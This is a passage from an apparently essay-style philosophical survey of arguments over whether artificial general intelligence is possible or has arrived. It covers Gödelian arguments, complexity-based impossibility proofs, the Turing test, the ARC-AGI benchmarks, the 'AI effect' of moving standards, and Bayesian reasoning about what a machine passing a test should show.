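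### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to use mathematical logic to show that machines have a limit. Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. For any such system F, we can construct a sentence G that in effect means "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

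Lucas held that every machine is a concrete instance of some formal system, and that for each machine there is therefore a sentence that it can't prove "but which we can see to be true". He concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The quotation appears in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against Lucas.

The weak point is the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, we have to know that F is consistent. We may know this about a simple textbook system, but nobody would know it about a program complicated enough to match a human mind. Hilary Putnam had made this objection by 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

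The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by having the mathematician reason about herself. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof humans can follow. She trusts those methods, so she takes F to be free of error, and she can then see that a Gödel sentence for F combined with that supposition is true. But F can't prove that sentence, so F didn't capture all her methods after all. The argument requires her to be certain that her methods never lead to a falsehood. David Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, without any assumption about machines, so it is the one to give up. Mathematicians make mistakes, and a machine that also makes mistakes and corrects some of them needn't behave like a consistent formal system.

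If Lucas's argument worked, it would limit machines only in an obscure area of logic. It wouldn't stop a machine from running a company or doing important mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among recent achievements. An account of how a mathematician's brain finds proofs would refute Lucas directly if it were detailed enough to show that a computer could do the same.

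### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that an AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because the way people behave in dialogue cannot be modeled mathematically. Later evidence has weakened this argument. In a Turing test that researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that passing for a person in a chat falls short of following a conversation wherever it leads, but that reply makes their premise much harder to test.

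Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue more broadly, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that a human being in natural and social surroundings is a complex system, which depends on context, keeps evolving and never settles down. Such systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases doesn't tell us what will happen to one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. On average, the money grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and each pair multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is about 130 times the starting sum because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about half a percent of it left.

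They apply this to machine learning. A program learns by reducing its errors on a sample of past cases. According to statistical theory, it will do well on new cases if these come from the same distribution as the sample. In a non-ergodic world the new cases come from a different distribution, so the theory gives no such guarantee. They conclude that no amount of training can prepare a machine for human life.

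But an AI without a guarantee of success may still succeed. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and as strict materialists they accept that a physical object can do this. Their example also weakens their argument. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a schoolchild can model it and correctly predict that most players will go broke. In warning that such a simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems, they concede that non-ergodicity alone isn't the obstacle.

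A common objection to their view is that brains obey physical laws, and a powerful enough computer could simulate anything that does. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state for some 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings. This is a good reply to anyone who plans to build AGI by copying a brain atom by atom. But in the same reply they say that their claim is about "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models" and is compatible with simulation being possible in principle.

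William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes a "logical cannot" from an "epistemic cannot". Alan Turing established a logical cannot when he proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. An epistemic cannot means only that nobody yet knows how to do something. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book claims the first kind of impossibility but supports it by listing what existing mathematics fails to do and by citing physicists who doubted that better methods would come.

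Rapaport also denies that we need a perfect model of the brain. Engineers built steam engines they could not fully analyse. People get by on partial and often mistaken pictures of the world, and AI only has to come within the range of human ability. I think this is the most damaging objection, because Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on machine intelligence having to emulate ours.

Landgrebe and Smith do claim that there are limits to what machines can do, and *Why machines do not understand* (2023) adds that machines will never have a will or consciousness either. They predict that machines will fail tests built from constantly renewed material that developers can't train for, because machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games counts against this, though Landgrebe and Smith could say that games with fixed rules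 are the kind of simple system they exempt. They put more weight on the failings of older benchmarks. OpenAI dropped the programming test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding material flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 problems it audited. Some of those flaws caused the test to reject correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that none of this proves AGI impossible.

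### A theorem about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer the mathematical proof that Rapaport asked for. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. They give her perfect data and any learning method, present or future. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists and she only has to find it.

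They then set her a very low standard. With a reasonable chance of success, she must find a program A, no larger than her computer can hold, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, her program has to produce one of them with a probability only slightly above 1 percent.

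Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the work grows astronomically as situations get longer. Their proof uses a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. We are given a source of data and must say whether some small program predicts it perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We are promised that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on the puzzle's data and check whether the result beat chance. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so no fast learning method exists.

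Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The puzzle's data can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of codes designed to be unpredictable, but human behaviour is far more orderly. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns human behaviour but fails on the puzzle. Guerzhoy adds that if we replaced "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to recognise images, which machines have done for years, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Similarly, sudoku is intractable on grids of unlimited size, but people still solve newspaper puzzles.

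I think his objection succeeds, but it doesn't show that human-like AI can be learned, and he doesn't claim that it does. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" mathematically and accounting for how some learning methods suit some kinds of data, as certain networks suit images.

A repaired theorem would limit what engineers can achieve by a particular route in a realistic amount of time. It wouldn't show that machines can't be general in a non-human way, since Dr. Ingenia's goal is to reproduce human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems behave qualitatively differently from people and that rigorous tests will quickly expose this. That conclusion is testable, and a system that kept matching people under such tests would count against it. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, and a sceptic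 who relies on that can explain away any result. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated in a Radboud University press release that AI models will never adequately substitute for understanding and replicating human thought.

### Judging machines as we judge people

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. The four work at the University of California San Diego in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports their reasoning. We judge whether other people are intelligent by what they say and what problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and his colleagues argue that fairness requires us to judge machines the same way, and that by this standard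 language models have given us more evidence than we usually ask of a human being.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had met the lower two, and noted that very few people meet the highest.

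They also reject several proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it needn't be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets those standards, and that it needn't work the way a brain does, since a brain is only one way of building a mind. They don't think it needs a body either, and cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also don't think it must set its own goals, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which they picture answering questions accurately but only when asked.

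Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the four define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later call it bias to ask for tasks that involve a body. Will Conner objected that an intelligence might have to form new goals in new situations to count as *general*, and that the oracle doesn't show otherwise. He has a point, because we might well call the oracle intelligent without knowing whether it is generally intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

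None of these objections affects the main idea, which is a serious challenge to Searle. If a machine's conversation is no evidence of understanding, it is unclear why a colleague's would be. Critics of the Chinese Room have long raised this point, known as the "other minds" reply. Anyone who claims that AI can never be truly general, even in principle, needs to explain why the same behaviour should count for less when a machine produces it.

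### The giant look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in the comments at Daily Nous that a machine can behave intelligently without being intelligent. He described an enormous table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next remark beside each. A machine that only looked up the right line could pass any typed test. Maudlin says nobody would call that machine intelligent, though the people who wrote the table would have been.

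Maudlin argues that when we infer that someone is intelligent, we are looking for the best explanation of what they do, and we should use everything we know. We know that other people have brains like ours, so we reasonably suppose that they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. If we learned that someone had been reading answers off a phone, we would change our minds, although the answers would be the same. Likewise, a glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that somebody has been making realistic wax pears. He concludes that treating a machine's answers differently from a person's isn't bias. He would give more credit to a silicon-based alien that had evolved than to a computer.

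The lookup table shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it is a poor guide to what explains the behaviour of actual machines. If a language has 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin calls the table's size irrelevant, and it is irrelevant to the conceptual point. But it matters when we infer the best explanation of a machine's behaviour, because it rules out the table as an explanation of any long conversation that nobody has had before. Astra can't be looking up complete answers to everything, so it must be working some of them out.

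Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from a human could ever perform well enough to count as truly intelligent. He said that it couldn't on the basis of output alone. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. We can say that the table is unintelligent because we know exactly how it works and that it only stores answers. We know much less about language models. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Maudlin admits that we don't know how people produce good answers either, which makes it hard to say whether the two processes are similar enough.

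Chen and his co-authors can't treat good answers as settling whether an AI is general, because how it arrives at them is also evidence. Maudlin needs to say which features of the human process matter. If he chose something like combining existing knowledge to solve a new problem, researchers could look for it inside a model and might prove him wrong. If he requires evolution and a childhood, no machine we build could qualify, and he should explain why intelligence depends on them.

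Like the Chinese Room, the table limits only what a machine's performance amounts to, not how well it can perform. It is also less of a problem for some definitions, such as François Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. That definition already excludes the table, because the table's makers put in every answer beforehand and the machine acquires no skill.

### Strange intelligence

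Shortfall sceptics can point to something that a child can do and the latest model can't, and predict that there will always be something of the kind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think this is probably correct, because people will likely keep some strengths that machines lack as long as machines are built differently from us, but they deny that much follows from it.

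In their view, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it works. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and AI "strange" because it has a different structure and history. We should therefore expect AI to do some things far better than any person and to fail at others that we find trivial. Because abilities tend to go together in people, a foolish mistake is much better evidence of wider difficulties in a person than in a machine.

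The main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which causes a program to call a strawberry a toy poodle. Critics took such errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool us even once we know the trick, and we don't usually take that as proof that we lack general intelligence. We also can't sense electric fields in water, as some fish do, or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Yann LeCun concludes from such limits that people aren't general at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude only that an intelligence can be general and still have gaps.

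This undermines the premise that shortfall sceptics need. If true generality meant matching people in every respect, an AI would have to match either all people, which no individual does, or a typical person, who has gaps too. A sceptic may still insist on defining generality this way, and Burnell and colleagues come close to doing so when they require a system to at least match people on each of ten faculties. But lagging on an entire faculty, such as memory, is a much bigger failing than making a mistake about a strawberry.

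Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge a limit to their defence when they say that isolated failures prove little *on their own*. By their definition, a system that fails at many kinds of task in many settings is less general, however strange it is. Astra's failure on four freelance projects in five can't be explained by an odd blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that a high score on one type of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability.

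### What the best models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by researchers at Google in November 2026, is the most careful survey of such failures so far. Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that people had mocked on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Every question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and embarrassing to get wrong, and at least one leading model from the first half of 2026 had to have failed it. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. After further checks, 136 questions remained, each with three close variants, for a total of 544.

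They asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get an entire family right, which means answering each of the four versions correctly four times in a row. The second measure is so strict that a system whose mistakes fell at random would need 99 percent accuracy to pass 85 percent of families, since 0.99¹⁶ is about 0.85.

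| | Single try | All sixteen tries | All sixteen, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| One person | 90.8%, original questions only | Not tested | Not tested |

The bottom row shows that individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. Every one of these models scored higher on a single try across the whole set, even though the researchers had selected questions that people could do and some models couldn't. They attribute all the human misses to human error, not to unclear questions. In the larger pool they chose from, one question asked about an event that never happened, and three people out of four answered with the name of a real treaty.

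The drop from the first column to the second is a gap in the models' reliability, as Kelly and colleagues say, and it matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But they didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so we can't say that people are more reliable. A person with 90.8 percent accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get all four versions right, with one try at each, only about 68 percent of the time. Real people's mistakes probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but we have no reason to think it would reach 100 percent.

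The models do differ from people in where they go wrong. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. The types of question people found hardest tended to be the ones models did best on, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel had predicted nine months earlier.

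Longer reasoning doesn't help much with vision. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for getting all sixteen answers right fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another benchmark, also found consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 short image questions that people find easy. Some of the other errors look more like inattention. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a famous riddle even though the question had changed a key detail.

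Toby Walsh has more or less won his bet about Astra and the eight-year-old. GPT-6 Astra failed about 2 percent of the questions, or roughly eleven, even with four tries. The people in the study weren't eight-year-olds, but some of the questions would probably suit a child that age.

### Whether the gaps will always be there

These results support the claim that the best models have shortfalls now. They don't show that the shortfalls will last, and the trend suggests they may not. GPT-6.2 Astra came out within three months of GPT-6 Astra and raised the score on vision families from 73.9 to 90.2 percent. Todd's example of the unfinished Pokémon games also stopped being true after a few months.

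Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that current models got wrong, and the same method could keep turning up shortfalls in later models indefinitely. As long as a machine makes any mistakes that people don't, a determined search will find some. It might take a thousand attempts to find one instead of ten, but the shortfall sceptic would still be right, even though the system had become far more capable. Falling short in "at least one respect" is such a weak condition that we learn almost nothing from it about how general a system is.

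The claim that AI will always fall short of people in some way is very hard to refute. We would have to compare a system with people on everything people do, and a sceptic could always suggest one more task. Even a system that passed would show only that the shortfall was not permanent, and the sceptic might by then have raised the standard. The claim becomes testable when someone names the task, the people for comparison and a date. For instance, a sceptic could predict that at the end of 2030 no AI will count the keys on a crowded key ring as reliably as an ordinary adult. *Humanity's First Exam* found that overlapping objects of this kind repeatedly caused errors, so this is a reasonable prediction. But if it came true, it would show only that AI was still less reliable at counting keys, and someone who thought a system was generally intelligent would have little reason to change their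 mind.

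## When it is reasonable to raise the standard after a machine meets it

A machine's success sometimes reveals that a test was worse than anyone had thought, and then it would be foolish to keep the old standard. But a sceptic who names a task, watches a machine do it and then names a harder one seems to be cheating. AI researchers have complained for half a century that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which they call the *AI effect*.

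### Whatever machines haven't done yet

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made the complaint that Douglas Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said he had been talking about intelligence, not AI. Colleagues of John McCarthy, who named the field, remember him grumbling that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

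One version of Tesler's remark is about what we call AI, and the other is about what we count as intelligence. Software that reads printed text was once AI research and is now a feature of office scanners. It is harmless to stop calling it "AI", because nobody has changed their mind about what the software can do. Deciding that reading no longer counts as evidence of intelligence is a bigger step, and we can ask for a reason. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to call it "just computation". Understanding how a system works would be a poor reason on its own, since neuroscientists may one day understand how people read, too.

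### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and critics said that it had won by brute force. The year before, after an earlier version of the machine won a single game against Kasparov, Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

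Hofstadter had a good reason to revise his standard after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although doing so looks like a textbook case of the AI effect. He had predicted that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue couldn't play draughts. Anyone could check that without having an opinion on whether machines think. His revision was also modest. He said that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could win at chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

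Chess seemed a good test because skill at it is fairly informative about people. Nobody can search millions of positions, so a person who plays brilliantly must be using memory, planning and judgement that are useful elsewhere. We easily make the same inferences about machines. In the lab experiments of *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants relied heavily on how hard a maths problem was for people when they predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it, although that difficulty was unrelated to ChatGPT's actual performance.

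### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing was describing how we would come to judge machines, not proposing a test of what intelligence really is. Many later writers treated passing the game as a sign of intelligence, but others rejected that idea long before any machine came close to passing. John Searle's Chinese Room argument already assumes a machine whose answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone who makes Searle's objection today isn't raising the standard.

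The pass came in the 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that nearly 500 people took part. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, for five minutes or, in a replication, fifteen. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character. Without that instruction, judges took it for the human only 36 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4o 21 percent of the time and ELIZA 23 percent. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to turn a user's remarks into questions.

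Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers (not the Leon Bergen who argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived), said the result "forces us to rethink what it measures". He thinks the Turing test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. The models won partly by making the mistakes a person would make, and he doubts this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

The results support Bergen's interpretation, though we might suspect him of protecting human pride because he offered it after a machine had passed. GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can't, so a good test of intelligence would have given them very different scores. GPT-4.5's success rate also halved when the researchers left out the character, even though its intelligence can hardly have halved. Jones and Bergen (2024) had already found, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, that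 style and social manner mattered more than intelligence as people traditionally understand it. In that study, which used a simpler version of the test with one conversation partner at a time, judges recognised real people as human only 67 percent of the time, so failing the test is weak evidence about intelligence too.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In François Chollet's first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet wrote then that a program that matched people on the test could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, many tasks that normally take human-like intelligence. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent in its most expensive configuration. Chollet replied that this did not make it AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. Three months later ARC Prize released a harder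 version, with puzzles that took people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds, and in March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". Taken literally, that phrase would let ARC Prize raise the standard forever. But the paper also gives a specific reason for retiring the older puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, so that little in the real test is new to it.

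ARC Prize had some evidence that models had seen a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers that stand for colours. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Both were right, although the prompt didn't explain the colour code or mention ARC. This is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on Gemini's score, though it doesn't prove that practice alone produced its answers.

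The explanation also implies that models should do badly when the format changes, and at first they did. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that one system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 percent on the second test by the end of 2025. In March 2026, none of the leading models that ARC Prize tested scored above 0.5 percent on the third. Part of that drop was deliberate, because ARC Prize tries to make each test "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, technical report, 2026). But six months after those results, Astra nearly completed the games. Attributing that to practice as well would require new evidence, because the colour-code evidence comes from a different model and a different test.

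Contest results are another reason for caution about both tests. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best scored 91.25 percent. The previous year's winner, a fairly small model trained on synthetic puzzles, had scored 24.03 percent. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for the ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56 percent. If these entries are as specialised as last year's, narrow systems can now solve the puzzles, much as Deep Blue could win at chess, and a high score on the games may not require much generality either.

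### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has some trait, such as the ability to learn whatever a person can. We have a test that 95 percent of systems with the trait pass, along with 5 percent of systems without it. Out of 1,000 such systems, about 100 have the trait and 95 of those pass. Of the other 900, 45 pass. So 95 of the 140 systems that pass have the trait, or about 68 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

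P(trait | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Then we find that systems we know on other grounds to lack the trait pass 60 percent of the time. At that rate, 540 of the 900 systems without the trait pass, and only 95 of the 635 systems that pass have it, about 15 percent. A pass that had looked like strong evidence is now very weak evidence, although the machine's score hasn't changed.

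Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiment gives a rough real example. Judges identified people as human 67 percent of the time and ELIZA as human 22 percent of the time. If we treat those as the pass rates with and without the trait and again start from a probability of 10 percent, one judge's verdict of "human" raises it only to about 25 percent.

The 60 percent has to come from systems like Deep Blue or ELIZA, whose limits we can establish without the test. A sceptic with no such systems to point to might reason that a machine has passed, that machines lack the trait, and that the test must therefore let through things that lack it. Her argument is circular, because the test was supposed to help decide whether this machine has the trait. In effect, she has set the starting probability that it does at zero. Zero times 0.95 is still zero, so no test could change her mind.

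A surprising pass can still be a reason to trust a test less. Suppose we think a machine has a 10 percent chance of having the trait. We don't know whether the test is hard, so that 5 percent of systems without the trait pass, or easy, so that 60 percent do, and we think the two equally likely. A pass is much more probable if the test is easy, so after seeing one we should be about 82 percent confident that it is. But we should also raise the probability that the machine has the trait to about 25 percent. A sceptic who attributes the whole surprise to the test is mistaken, because a pass is at least weak evidence of the trait as long as systems with it pass more often than systems without it.

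Philosophers of science call a change to a theory *ad hoc* if it only protects the theory from an awkward result and implies nothing new that anyone could check. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. His suggestion was not ad hoc, because he also calculated where astronomers should find the planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot.

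A critic who raises the standard for AI can do the same. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said he suspected it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Anyone can check that prediction, and Astra's failure on about four in five freelance projects is some evidence for it. If later models succeed at such work, he should count it in their favour.

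### Do people redefine what is human?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, they often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. They tested this in five studies with 5,111 people altogether. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main ones. Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do, such as remember and use logic and language. The other ten, including humour, morality, beliefs and love, seemed distinctively human, and a survey of 200 people confirmed the division.

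About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees did. In a later study, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

But participants did not downgrade logic, language or the other attributes that people share with AI, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. This is the result most relevant to Tesler's complaint that an ability loses its standing once a machine has it. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to humanity without thinking general intelligence requires it. So the experiments suggest a motive for raising the standard, but they don't show that people think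 less of an ability because a machine has acquired it.

The effect may also have changed. Santoro and Monin note in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. After reading a language model's responses, participants in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) considered the abilities to act and to feel less uniquely human than before. However, this may be because reading an AI's output affects people differently from reading about AI.

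Even proving someone's motive for raising the standard wouldn't show that they were wrong to raise it. Hofstadter may well have been dismayed by Deep Blue, but he was still right that it could only play chess.

### Lowering the standard

People who want a machine to succeed can make the opposite mistake. In 2014 organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 percent of the judges that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its clumsy English and its ignorance. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 percent from Turing's forecast of how well machines would play the game by the year 2000, but Turing had not said that playing that well would count as thinking. ELIZA scored 23 percent in the later experiments, not far below the organisers' pass mark.

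A developer can also lower the standard without announcing a change if it defines AGI by one requirement and then emphasises a result on another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but its launch announcement for Astra highlighted a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks.

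A developer can also explain away a failure, as OpenAI did when it blamed the official harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. Like a sceptic's doubt about a pass, this excuse should be judged by whether there is evidence for it apart from the unwelcome score. OpenAI had some evidence: the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics, and once it could keep its reasoning, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

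ARC Prize has since relaxed its rules somewhat. In the spring it said it would not use a harness for official scores, because a future AGI shouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". Since September it has reported results obtained with the developers' own memory features alongside the standard results. That seems fair, since those features weren't made for the games and readers can see both numbers.

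### Rules for a fair revision

The simplest safeguard is to say what a pass would show before the result is known. ARC Prize did this in its advance warning about ARC-AGI-3, so it wasn't inconsistent when it withheld the label from Astra. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was wrong, but it was useful for the same reason, since everyone could see exactly what Deep Blue had refuted.

Anyone who changes the standard after a machine meets it should give a reason that would make sense to someone who didn't know a machine had passed. One such reason is that ELIZA does as well as GPT-4o on the test. "It's only a machine" doesn't qualify. The reason should also apply to failures. If a test is too unreliable for a pass to count in a machine's favour, it is fair to ask how much a fail should count against the machine.

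The new standard should apply to people as well. Rapaport describes "incredulous" judges who in effect compare an AI with an ideal human, one who has most or all of the features that experts consider part of intelligence. Plenty of real people would fail that comparison. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of its games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and its human baseline for each level leaves out everyone who didn't complete that level. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation. If those tests require inventing something important, most people would fail them, and we don't normally conclude that such people lack general intelligence.

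Finally, anyone who raises the standard should say what would meet it. Chollet did so in 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is better than promising harder tests indefinitely, but it makes the threshold almost as hard to reach as the shortfall sceptic's. He could fix this by limiting the search for such tasks, for instance by declaring the standard met if ten experienced puzzle designers fail to find one in a month.

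## General intelligence as a fixed property of a system

Anyone who says a new test measures general intelligence better than the old one seems to assume that general intelligence is a real thing to measure. Realists fully accept that assumption. If a system has or lacks general intelligence regardless of anyone's standards, we could all be wrong about Astra, just as doctors were once wrong about which fevers to classify together. The oldest evidence for such a property comes from testing people.

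### Correlated test scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

Psychologists look for *g* with factor analysis, which searches a table of correlations for a few unseen quantities that could account for them. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Suppose there are ten tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The best single total then captures

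(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55

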